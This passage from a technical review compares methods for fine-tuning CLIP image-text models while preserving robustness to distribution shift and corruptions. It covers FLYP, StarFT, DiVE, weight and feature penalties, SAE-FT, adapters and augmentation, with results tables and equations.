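FLYP's clearest gain over LP-FT was 4.4 points, on Rendered SST2 with 32 shots. Results on PatchCamelyon varied by several points between random samples. In few-shot tests on ImageNet with averaged weights, FLYP beat LP-FT under natural shift by 1.5 points with 4 shots and 0.8 with 16.

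### Does matching the pretraining loss explain the gain?

Goyal and colleagues suspect that FLYP works because its loss is exactly the one CLIP was built with. Other candidates are the trained text encoder, the variety of captions and the information that caption embeddings carry about which classes are similar. To separate these explanations, they changed one part of the method at a time:

| Change to FLYP | Effect on accuracy or F1 |
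|---|---|
| Use cross-entropy, with caption embeddings as the head and both encoders trained | Much worse on ImageNet. On iWildCam, 2 points lower on the reference set and 0.6 lower under shift |
| Freeze the text encoder | Worse on ImageNet. On iWildCam, 2.5 and 1.3 points lower |
| Add cross-entropy to the contrastive loss with equal weight | On iWildCam, 2.6 and 0.5 points lower |
| Stop counting same-class captions as wrong | 1.3 points lower on PatchCamelyon |
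| Use one caption phrasing instead of 80 | No change on ImageNet or its shifts |
| Halve the batch size | 1 point lower on ImageNet's shifts, 0.5 lower on FMoW's and no clear change on iWildCam |

The variety of captions doesn't explain the gain, since one phrasing works as well as 80. Training the text encoder helps but doesn't explain the whole gain, since training it with cross-entropy works less well.

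The test with same-class captions gave the most surprising result, since removing an apparent mistake from the loss made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly. But the change may have hurt because so many captions in a batch are identical. A PatchCamelyon batch holds 256 images, about 128 per class, and every image in a class has the same caption. If the correct caption scores 4 and the wrong one 1, the unchanged loss gives the right class a total probability of 0.95. Without the other same-class captions, a single copy of the correct caption is compared with 128 copies of the wrong one, and its probability falls to 0.14. Training then keeps making large updates for images that the model already classifies correctly, which could do damage whatever loss CLIP had used in pretraining.

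FLYP also differs from pretraining in its batches, which have 512 images instead of 32,768, and in its captions, which repeat a fixed set of class names. The experiments show that the contrastive loss and a trained text encoder work better together than either does alone, but they are weaker evidence that the match with pretraining is the reason. Robustness also doesn't require the contrastive loss or a trained text encoder. Morelli and colleagues use cross-entropy with a penalty on changes in the image features, and claim results on ImageNet and its shifts that match or exceed the best methods.

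### Later comparisons on natural shifts

FLYP's advantage depends mainly on which baseline it is compared with. The table gives average accuracy (in %) on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. It omits ObjectNet because the later papers do. The ViT-B/32 results come from *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Goyal and colleagues and from the 2025 StarFT paper by Kim and colleagues.

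| Model and source | Zero-shot | Plain fine-tuning | FLYP | FLYP's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Goyal and colleagues | 59.5 | 55.3 | 60.5 | +5.2 |
| ViT-B/16, Kim and colleagues | 59.5 | 59.1 | 60.6 | +1.5 |
| ViT-L/14, Kim and colleagues | 72.0 | 65.2 | 72.8 | +7.6 |
| ViT-B/32, Chopra and colleagues | 49.9 | 47.6 | 49.7 | +2.1 |

For ViT-B/16, FLYP's score hardly changes between papers, while plain fine-tuning improves by almost 4 points, so part of FLYP's original advantage probably came from a weak baseline. A weak baseline doesn't explain all of it, because FLYP's gain for ViT-L/14 is large and plain fine-tuning did badly there even in the newer paper.

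In Chopra and colleagues' headline averages, FLYP scores 55.3%, below plain fine-tuning (56.6%) and the zero-shot model (57.4%). Each figure is the mean of two averages, one over three natural shifts (ImageNet-A is counted separately) and one over eight other datasets, including cars, flowers and textures, that the models were not trained on. On the natural shifts, FLYP scores 56.3%, slightly ahead of plain fine-tuning (56.0%) and the zero-shot model (55.6%). The deficit comes from the other eight datasets, where FLYP averages 54.4%, plain fine-tuning 57.2% and the zero-shot model 59.3%.

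The training setup probably also put FLYP at a disadvantage. Chopra and colleagues used the same optimisation schedule for every method, whereas Goyal and colleagues tuned each one separately. FLYP reached 72.2% on ImageNet in the 2026 comparison, against 74.9% for plain fine-tuning, but it was the more accurate of the two in the original tests.

In another comparison, FLYP again lost accuracy on other tasks, but plain fine-tuning lost more. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on ten other datasets. Average accuracy on those datasets fell from 66.0% for the zero-shot model to 49.5% with FLYP and 35.7% with plain fine-tuning. FLYP probably loses accuracy because its captions contain only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, but updating the text encoder changes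 the embeddings of all other names too.

### FLYP on small datasets

On ImageNet-RIB, where models are fine-tuned on one ImageNet variant and tested on seven others, Hwang and colleagues found that FLYP rarely prevented the collapse in robustness. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the mean robustness improvement was −30.9 with FLYP and −31.2 with plain fine-tuning. For the LAION-2B version, the scores were −36.6 and −37.4. FLYP helped the LAION-400M version more, raising its score from −32.5 to −26.0, but the model still lost far more accuracy than would be acceptable in practice.

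FLYP helped slightly on models with less pretraining data, where plain fine-tuning did less damage. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on 12 million pairs, it improved the score from −7.1 to −4.4. It did worse than plain fine-tuning on five of the 13 models, including OpenAI's ResNet-50 (−26.1 against −24.1).

These experiments differ from the original ones in several ways. Hwang and colleagues used SGD, for example, whereas Goyal and colleagues used AdamW. AdamW at a low learning rate largely prevents the collapse even with plain fine-tuning, so a different loss cannot be expected to repair damage that comes mostly from the optimizer settings.

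Batch size matters too. Hwang and colleagues used batches of 64 images, so the contrastive loss compared each image with at most 63 wrong captions. Goyal and colleagues had already lost a point of accuracy under distribution shift on ImageNet when they reduced the batch size from 512 to 256. The benchmark is good evidence that FLYP doesn't protect a model from badly chosen training settings, but little evidence of how FLYP performs on small datasets with its usual settings.

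### StarFT

Kim and colleagues found that FLYP can make CLIP rely more on backgrounds. They fine-tuned the model on ImageNet, then tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which most birds appear against their usual background. FLYP was less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the unusual combinations, such as a water bird on land.

StarFT (spurious textual alignment regularization) adds a penalty to FLYP's loss to discourage this. A language model first lists features that might mislead an image classifier. It suggests background, texture and resolution, and then specific descriptions such as "in the mountains", "rough" or "blurred". In each training step, the method attaches a random description to every caption, for example "a photo of a lemon in the mountains". It then works out how each image's probability is distributed over the altered captions, leaving out those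 of the image's own class. The penalty is the difference between the fine-tuned model's distribution q and the zero-shot model's distribution q̃:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StarFT}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde q_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. Suppose a photograph shows a lemon on a beach, and the only altered captions of other classes are "an orange on the beach" and "a crane in the mountains". If the zero-shot model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the fine-tuned model 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.15. The fine-tuned model associates the photograph more strongly with the beach caption than the zero-shot model does, and the penalty pushes its probabilities back toward the zero-shot values. The weight λ starts at 0.5 and shrinks during training.

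On the four shifts, StarFT raises FLYP's accuracy from 60.6% to 64.4% for ViT-B/16 and from 72.8% to 76.1% for ViT-L/14. It also raises ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points. On Waterbirds, it improves worst-group accuracy by 14.3 points and average accuracy by 3.0 points without training on that dataset.

The misleading descriptions may account for only a small part of the gain on the ImageNet shifts. CaRot, another method in the comparison, also adds a penalty to the contrastive loss that keeps the model's outputs close to earlier ones, but it doesn't use misleading descriptions. It reaches 63.7% with ViT-B/16, so most of StarFT's improvement over FLYP can be achieved without them. The Waterbirds result is better evidence that the descriptions work as Kim and colleagues intended.

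### DiVE

DiVE (difference vector equalization) tries to preserve the distances between embeddings. Suzuki and colleagues start from the vector by which fine-tuning moves each embedding. For an image x and a caption t, these difference vectors are

$$u(x) = \bar g_{\text{ft}}(x) - \bar g_{\text{pre}}(x), \qquad v(t) = \bar h_{\text{ft}}(t) - \bar h_{\text{pre}}(t)$$

If every embedding moved by the same vector m, the distances between them would stay the same, because (a + m) − (b + m) = a − b. DiVE therefore penalises differences between these vectors. It measures them on a separate reference set, CC3M, which has about 3 million images with captions on many subjects. For a batch of B reference pairs, the full loss is

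$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DiVE}} = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left(\lVert u_j - m\rVert^2 + \lVert v_j - m\rVert^2 + \lVert u_j - v_j\rVert^2\right)$$

where m is a running average of the difference vectors. The first two terms keep all the embeddings moving together, and the third keeps each image moving with its own caption.

To check whether this preserves the layout of the embeddings, Suzuki and colleagues computed the distances between all pairs of embeddings before and after fine-tuning and correlated the two sets. The correlation was 0.825 for FLYP and 0.981 for DiVE. Accuracy with ViT-B/16 improved as well (in %; iWildCam in macro F1):

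| Fine-tuning data | Measure | FLYP | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Reference test set | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet | Five shifts | 59.5 | 63.2 |
| ImageNet | Ten other datasets | 49.5 | 63.7 |
| iWildCam | Reference test set | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| iWildCam | Shifted test set | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| iWildCam | Ten other datasets | 51.0 | 65.3 |
| FMoW | Reference test set | 68.6 | 69.9 |
| FMoW | Shifted test set | 41.3 | 42.3 |
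| FMoW | Ten other datasets | 45.1 | 65.1 |

The largest gain is on the ten other datasets, where a model fine-tuned on ImageNet with DiVE comes within about 2 points of the zero-shot model's 66.0%. Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the reference set. With 8,000 reference images instead of 3 million, DiVE scored 55.2% on those datasets and 60.6% on the five shifts. With 118,000, it scored 62.2% and 62.3%, so a moderately large set gives most of the benefit.

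Training on more captions with the ordinary contrastive loss worked less well than using DiVE's penalty. ARF, which applies that loss to the same reference set, reached 61.3% under shift and 55.6% on the other datasets. Either part of DiVE's penalty alone (the first two terms or the third) gave at least 62.6% on both.

It is less clear that equal movement is better than no movement. Suzuki and colleagues compared DiVE with SnD, which penalises any movement of the reference images' embeddings, and SnD reached only 60.7% and 54.4%. But SnD does not constrain the captions, and its settings preserved the layout of the embeddings much less well. The reference embeddings also barely move under DiVE, with difference vectors averaging between 0.0001 and 0.001 in length. A fairer test would use a version that holds both images and captions in place with the same strength. Strengthening SnD's penalty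 improved accuracy on other datasets but severely reduced ImageNet accuracy, which gives some support to Suzuki and colleagues' explanation.

### Compared with averaging weights

On the four shifts that all the papers share, StarFT and DiVE are about as robust as WiSE-FT. These are results for ViT-B/16 (accuracy in %):

| Method | ImageNet | Four natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 64.4 |
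| LP-FT, Goyal and colleagues | 81.7 | 60.9 |
| FLYP, Goyal and colleagues | 82.6 | 60.5 |
| FLYP with averaged weights, Goyal and colleagues | 82.9 | 63.7 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 64.7 |

Suzuki and colleagues describe their model as pretrained on LAION-400M, but its zero-shot scores match those of OpenAI's model in Goyal and colleagues' paper, so the comparison is probably fair. StarFT and DiVE improve on WiSE-FT by about a point on ImageNet and hardly at all under distribution shift. Neither needs a mixing coefficient, but both must run the zero-shot model during training, and DiVE also needs a reference set. For someone who cares only about ImageNet's classes, averaging the weights after plain fine-tuning gets nearly the same result much more simply.

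## Does limiting how far the model moves preserve robustness?

Limiting how far a CLIP model moves during fine-tuning preserves much of the robustness to natural shifts that plain fine-tuning loses. With ViT-B/16, a penalty on changes in the image features gives 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 64.5% on four natural shifts, compared with 81.3% and 59.1% for plain fine-tuning. But averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights afterwards (WiSE-FT) does almost as well, and a simple penalty on the weights does no better than that.

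Some of these methods keep the weights close to their zero-shot values, and others do the same for the model's outputs or features. A few freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones. All the results below are for natural shifts.

### A penalty on the weights

The simplest method adds the squared distance from the zero-shot weights θ₀ to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

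The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At every step, the penalty pulls each weight back in proportion to how far it has moved. The only extra requirement is storing a copy of θ₀, which takes about 350 MB for the 87 million weights of a ViT-B/16 at 32-bit precision.

The penalty is closely related to averaging. Suppose that for a single weight w the training loss is h(w − w₁)², where w₁ is the value that plain fine-tuning reaches and h measures how sharply the loss rises around it. With the penalty added, the lowest loss is at

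$$w = \frac{h\,w_1 + \lambda\,w_0}{h+\lambda}$$

For each weight, the penalty gives WiSE-FT's average with α = h/(h + λ). If λ is 1, a weight with h = 9 moves 90% of the way to its fine-tuned value and a weight with h = 1 moves halfway, whereas WiSE-FT moves both by the same proportion. The penalty therefore keeps more of the changes that matter most to the training loss, which seems like an improvement.

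Wortsman and colleagues penalized ViT-B/16 for moving away from its pretrained weights, but no penalty strength λ they tried matched the best results from WiSE-FT, which interpolates between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights with a mixing coefficient α. They compared the two methods on ImageNet and the natural distribution shifts, varying λ and α. Changing the learning rate, training for fewer epochs and stopping early did not match WiSE-FT's best results either.

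Only methods that average weights reached the curve. One was an exponential moving average, which updates a running average μ of the weights after every training step:

$$\mu_t = \beta\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t, \qquad \mu_0 = \theta_0$$

After T steps, the zero-shot weights still make up a share βᵀ of the average. This is equivalent to WiSE-FT with α = 1 − βᵀ, using an average of the weights from the whole run in place of the final fine-tuned weights. With β = 0.99999 and 25,000 steps, α is about 0.22.

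Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) refines the quadratic penalty by giving each weight its own importance Fᵢ:

$$\lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

Fᵢ estimates how much the model's earlier task depends on weight i. In the one-weight example, α becomes h/(h + λF), so a weight that matters for both tasks ends up between its best values for each. Researchers developed such penalties for learning tasks in sequence. For ordinary fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work in which the simple quadratic penalty performed best.

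### Projection and selective decay

TPGM (trainable projected gradient method) sets a limit on movement. If a layer has moved further than a radius r from its zero-shot weights, the method pulls it back to that distance:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{r}{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert}\right)(\theta-\theta_0)$$

If a layer has moved twice as far from its pretrained weights as allowed, projection moves it halfway back, as WiSE-FT would with α = 0.5. TPGM learns a separate radius for each layer. SPD (selective projection decay) pulls back only some layers, leaving those whose updates keep reducing the loss free to move.

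Chopra and colleagues included both methods in their comparison of ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet with one optimization schedule (accuracy in %):

| Method | ImageNet | Three natural shifts | ImageNet-A | Eight other datasets | Headline average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 63.35 | 55.58 | 32.69 | 59.31 | 57.44 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.86 | 55.98 | 22.47 | 57.21 | 56.59 |
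| WiSE-FT | 70.20 | 56.06 | 32.60 | 60.40 | 58.05 |
| FLYP | 72.15 | 56.27 | 30.06 | 54.37 | 55.32 |
| TPGM | 74.13 | 56.90 | 32.38 | 58.23 | 57.56 |
| SPD | 73.68 | 56.59 | 32.07 | 58.01 | 57.53 |

WiSE-FT has the highest headline average only because of its results on the eight other datasets. That average is within 0.2 points of the mean of the natural-shift and other-dataset columns. TPGM beats WiSE-FT by 0.8 points on the three natural shifts and by almost 4 points on ImageNet. TPGM and SPD also avoid nearly all of the 10-point loss on ImageNet-A.

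However, the comparison probably uses an unfavourable mixing coefficient, α, for WiSE-FT. Averaging the fine-tuned and zero-shot weights multiplies the fine-tuned model's distance from the zero-shot weights by α. Chopra and colleagues report distances of 0.38 for plain fine-tuning and 0.08 for WiSE-FT, as fractions of the size of the zero-shot weights. If WiSE-FT started from that fine-tuned model, α was about 0.2.

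For ViT-B/16, raising WiSE-FT's α from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 5.3 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on the five shifts. In tests by Kim and colleagues (2024), ViT-B/32 reached 76.6% on ImageNet using WiSE-FT with α = 0.5, slightly above plain fine-tuning. TPGM's lead over WiSE-FT in the table might therefore disappear if WiSE-FT used a higher α.

### Is distance from the zero-shot weights a good warning sign?

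Chopra and colleagues argue that staying close to the pretrained weights is critical for preserving pretrained knowledge. Across their methods, distance from the zero-shot weights correlated at −0.82 with zero-shot accuracy. They report that models more than 0.30 away lost more than 15% of that accuracy.

The results include two clear exceptions. Plain fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.38 but lost only 2.1 points on the eight other datasets. PMG-AFT moved them by only 0.13 but lost 14.1 points. It is a method for resisting adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool the model. The three models that moved furthest were also trained on adversarial images, and they lost between 14.7 and 20.6 points. The damage seems to come more from adversarial training than from distance, so keeping the weights close to where they started does not guarantee robustness.

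### Matching outputs and contexts

Instead of restricting the weights, a penalty can restrict what the model computes. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Wortsman and colleagues tested a version that mixes the correct labels y with the zero-shot model's predictions:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x,\theta),\,y\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(f(x,\theta),\,f(x,\theta_0)\big)$$

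Here ℓ is the cross-entropy. The experiments trained only the classification head. Distillation did slightly better than the quadratic penalty in most cases, and WiSE-FT matched or beat both.

CAR-FT, from *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022), preserves the model's judgement of an image's context, such as whether it is a photograph or a sketch. The text encoder first turns a set of context descriptions into a matrix W_ctx. Comparing an image's features with this matrix gives a probability for each context. CAR-FT then penalises the difference between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' probabilities:

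$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAR-FT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ctx}}(x;\theta_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ctx}}(x;\theta)\big)$$

Suppose the zero-shot model gives "photo" a probability of 0.8 and "sketch" 0.2. If the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.19. The penalty does not apply to changes in the class prediction that leave the context probabilities the same.

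CAR-FT has to run a frozen copy of the image encoder on every training image. The context matrix stays the same, so the text encoder needs to run only once.

### Holding the features in place

A more direct approach penalizes changes in the image features. The penalty is λ‖r − r⁰‖², where r⁰ and r are an image's features before and after fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues use it as a baseline for SAE-FT, which is meant to control which features change as well as how much.

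SAE-FT relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each image's features as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Many entries correspond to recognisable concepts. For ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 2,048 entries, and the autoencoder keeps the 16 most active ones for each image:

$$s = \text{TopK}(W_e\, r), \qquad \tilde r = W_d\, s$$

The list s contains the strengths of the entries, and r̃ is the reconstruction of the original features. The autoencoder trains on the zero-shot model's features without labels, then stays fixed during fine-tuning. With Δr and Δs for the changes in r and s, and p for the number of entries, the fine-tuning loss is

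$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE-FT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\left(\lambda_1\lVert \Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0}|s_k|\right)$$

The first penalty discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express. The second discourages the model from activating entries that were inactive for the same image in the zero-shot model, but it does not penalize changes in the strength of entries that were already active.

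For example, Morelli and colleagues describe a fire truck that the zero-shot model mistakes for a pickup truck. The fine-tuned model can correct the mistake by strengthening the entry for "ladder" and weakening the one for "red paint". Activating an unrelated entry would incur a penalty.

On one A100 graphics processor, preparing the autoencoder for ImageNet takes about 70 minutes, compared with about 18 hours for ten epochs of fine-tuning. Storing the features takes 2.5 GB of disk space. Each training step is about 2% slower than in plain fine-tuning, and peak memory rises from 6.4 to 7.0 GB. Nearly all the extra memory is for the frozen encoder, which the simpler feature penalty also needs. CAR-FT should have about the same overhead per step. None of these methods slows down the finished model.

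### Does the choice of feature penalty matter?

The results for ViT-B/16 suggest that it matters very little on ImageNet and its natural shifts (accuracy in %; the last column averages CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL-10):

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | Four shifts | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 86.7 |
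| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 83.1 |
| CAR-FT | 81.9 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 85.2 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 64.4 | 86.5 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 64.4 | 87.3 |
| Squared feature penalty | 82.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 64.5 | 87.8 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 64.6 | 87.8 |

SAE-FT beats the squared penalty by only 0.1 points on ImageNet and on the shifts, which is about as much as its results vary between training runs. Two other penalties in the same paper, one on absolute changes and one based on the features' main directions of variation, scored 64.3% and 64.5% on the shifts. Morelli and colleagues call the gains over direct regularization marginal and present finer control as SAE-FT's main advantage.

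SAE-FT is also sensitive to its dictionary settings. Keeping 32 active entries instead of 16 lowered accuracy on the four shifts to 60.7%, and doubling the dictionary size lowered it to 62.4%. Morelli and colleagues did not retune the penalties for these versions, which may explain part of the loss. The squared penalty has no dictionary to tune, so it is more practical for ImageNet.

Beyond some point, keeping a model's features closer to those of the zero-shot model seems to add little robustness. Plain fine-tuning reduced the CKA similarity between the two sets of features to 0.40. The similarity was 0.83 with WiSE-FT and 1.00 with the squared penalty, yet the accuracies of these two methods under shift differ by only 0.1 points. WiSE-FT also kept only 43% of the zero-shot model's active dictionary entries, compared with 67% for the squared penalty and 78% for SAE-FT.

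The type of penalty mattered more on the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, where the zero-shot model has a macro F1 of 11.0 on the shifted test set. SAE-FT reached 38.1, though its result varied by 1.6 points between runs. The squared penalty reached 34.7, slightly below the 35.6 reported for plain fine-tuning. SAE-FT can change the strength of existing features, which may help when the task requires a larger change. On FMoW's satellite images, both penalties scored 42.8% in the worst region, compared with 40.2% for plain fine-tuning.

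### Training fewer parameters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has 768 rows and columns and the rank is 8, B and A together have 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in W₀. Training takes less memory because the optimizer keeps running averages only for the trained numbers. Adding the product of B and A to W₀ after training gives a model of the original size.

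Training so few parameters with LoRA did not preserve robustness in tests by Chopra and colleagues. LoRA scored 72.8% on ImageNet and 55.0% on the headline average, below plain fine-tuning on both. Adding SPD raised these scores only to 73.0% and 56.0%. LoRA limits the rank of the change to each weight matrix but not the size of that change, so it can still alter the features considerably.

R-Adapter, which Kim and colleagues (2024) propose, combines a small number of trainable parameters with weight averaging. It places a trainable matrix A after the attention and feed-forward blocks in every layer of both encoders. Each adapter is linear, so it can be merged with the original matrix W₀ before it:

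$$W_\alpha = W_0(I+\alpha A) = (1-\alpha)\,W_0 + \alpha\,W_0(I+A)$$

The right-hand side is WiSE-FT's average of the original and adapted matrices. Halving A therefore has the same effect as averaging them equally, but doesn't require storing two full models. R-Adapter also turns adapters off at random during training, keeps a moving average of their weights and uses a modified contrastive loss. It trains 20.5 million parameters for ViT-B/16, compared with 86.7 million in plain fine-tuning, and adds no computation to the finished model.

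Most of the method's robustness comes from the averaging. With ViT-B/32, the adapters alone scored 47.7% on the five natural shifts, below the zero-shot model's 48.7%. Scaling them down added 5.8 points. The complete method scored 54.3% on the shifts and 77.7% on ImageNet.

Very small adapters can work when labelled images are scarce. With 16 images per ImageNet class, a rank-1 version of R-Adapter trained only 60,000 parameters and scored 71.7% on ImageNet and 61.6% on four shifts. The full-rank version scored 73.9% and 62.4%.

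### Do these methods beat the WiSE-FT curve?

Some methods exceed the WiSE-FT curve that Wortsman and colleagues published for ViT-B/16, but not by much. The table compares each method with the point on that curve where ImageNet accuracy is closest (accuracy in %):

| Method | ImageNet | Four shifts | Closest WiSE-FT point (ImageNet / four shifts) | Difference under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR-FT | 81.9 | 62.5 | 82.1 / 64.1 (α = 0.55) | −1.6 |
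| Squared feature penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 82.6 / 62.8 (α = 0.65) | +1.7 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 82.6 / 62.8 (α = 0.65) | +1.8 |
| R-Adapter | 82.0 | 66.0 | 82.1 / 64.1 (α = 0.55) | +1.9 |

CAR-FT falls below the WiSE-FT curve, since WiSE-FT with α = 0.55 beats it on both measures. The feature penalties are slightly above the curve. At α = 0.4, WiSE-FT reaches 64.9% on the shifts, a little more than SAE-FT, but only 80.5% on ImageNet. SAE-FT and the squared penalty therefore mainly offer higher ImageNet accuracy for the same robustness. R-Adapter is more accurate under shift than WiSE-FT at any α, but it also uses weight averaging.

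The differences may partly reflect training settings, because the WiSE-FT curve comes from an older fine-tuning run. Morelli and colleagues ran both methods on SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-style model, which gives a closer comparison. Plain fine-tuning scored 82.8% on ImageNet and 60.5% on the four shifts. WiSE-FT with its best α scored 84.8% and 72.8%, and SAE-FT scored 85.3% and 73.0%. Both methods therefore improve accuracy under shift by over 12 points, and they differ from each other by at most half a point on either measure.

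## Does fine-tuning on altered images protect against corruptions?

Fine-tuning on altered images can make a CLIP encoder more stable under the alterations it trains on, but there is little evidence that the benefit extends to other corruptions. A 2026 method brings the embeddings of compressed and uncompressed images closer together while barely lowering clean accuracy, but it probably adds only about half a point of accuracy on the compressed images. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-C itself lowered two CLIP models' accuracy on other datasets by 13 to 15 points. Averaging the weights afterwards reduced that loss to 5.5 points.

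### Matching the embeddings of clean and altered images

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, fine-tune an image encoder without any labels. Their loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(f'(x),\,f'(P(x,k))\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(f(x),\,f'(x)\big)$$

Here f is the original encoder, f′ is the copy being trained and D is the set of training images. P(x, k) is image x altered with strength k, which changes from epoch to epoch. The first term pulls the embeddings of the clean and altered images together. The second keeps the embeddings of clean images close to their original values, so that they still match CLIP's class captions. The squared distance between two embeddings of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the second term is equivalent to a penalty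 on the squared distance between a clean image's original and new embeddings.

Without the second term, the encoder could minimize the first by giving every image the same embedding, but the model could then no longer tell a lemon from a crane.

Liu and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-L/14 on 20,000 ImageNet training images for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. They altered the images with JPEG compression at quality factors between 30 and 70. They measured stability by the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of an image and its altered versions. A radius of 0 means that compression does not change the embedding, and the maximum is 1.

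| λ | Average radius under JPEG compression | Zero-shot accuracy on clean ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.084 | 68.4% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 68.0% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.3% |

With λ = 0, compression hardly changes the embeddings, but accuracy is close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. With λ = 1, the default, the radius shrinks by a little over a quarter and accuracy falls by 0.4 points. The fine-tuned encoder is still less stable than DINO v2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without captions. The DINO v2 model of the same size has a radius of 0.038 without extra training.

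Liu and colleagues do not report the fine-tuned model's accuracy on compressed images, but their other results allow an estimate. Before fine-tuning, compression lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, to 65.1%. They found that accuracy falls roughly linearly as the radius grows. If the drop from compression shrank in proportion to the radius, it would be 2.4 points after fine-tuning, and accuracy on compressed images would be about 65.6%. Even if compression no longer lowered accuracy at all, fine-tuning would improve accuracy on compressed images by less than 3 points.

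They also do not establish whether training on JPEG compression makes the embeddings more stable under other alterations. This matters because several of the nine alterations they measured were more damaging than JPEG compression. Frosted-glass blur lowered the original model's accuracy by 9.4 points, defocus blur by 8.3 and frost by 7.0.

All nine alterations are also milder than the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They lowered accuracy by an average of 4.5 points, while a CLIP ViT-B/16 with the same clean accuracy lost 24.5 points on ImageNet-C in Wang and colleagues' tests. An encoder that is stable under moderate compression could still fail under the heavier compression in ImageNet-C.

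### Stronger augmentation during ordinary fine-tuning

A simpler approach is to alter the labelled images during ordinary fine-tuning and keep their labels. *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner* (2022) tested this with RandAug, which applies random operations such as rotations and contrast changes. Varying the number and strength of the operations had little effect on ImageNet accuracy. The paper suggests that CLIP's features are good enough to need only weak augmentation. Its full recipe raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.7%, mostly through changes meant to disturb the pretrained representation as little as possible.

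Those figures are for clean images. When Wortsman and colleagues varied learning rates and augmentation, they found that models with similar clean accuracy can differ greatly under distribution shift, though they did not test synthetic corruptions. Someone who chooses an augmentation by clean accuracy could therefore miss a gain or a loss on noisy images.

The recipe may also partly explain why the public checkpoints scored about 20 points higher on ImageNet-C after fine-tuning. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 checkpoint has an ImageNet accuracy of 85.3%, close to this recipe's result. If its training also used RandAug, the training images included changes in brightness and contrast, two of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

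*AugMix* (2019) describes a more varied kind of augmentation, designed for robustness to corruptions. It alters an image in several separate chains of operations and blends the results with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

Each chain cᵢ applies one to three random operations. The weights wᵢ are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending matters because a long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable.

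AugMix also adds a consistency loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predictions for the clean and altered versions of an image differ from their average p̄:

$$\text{JS}(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

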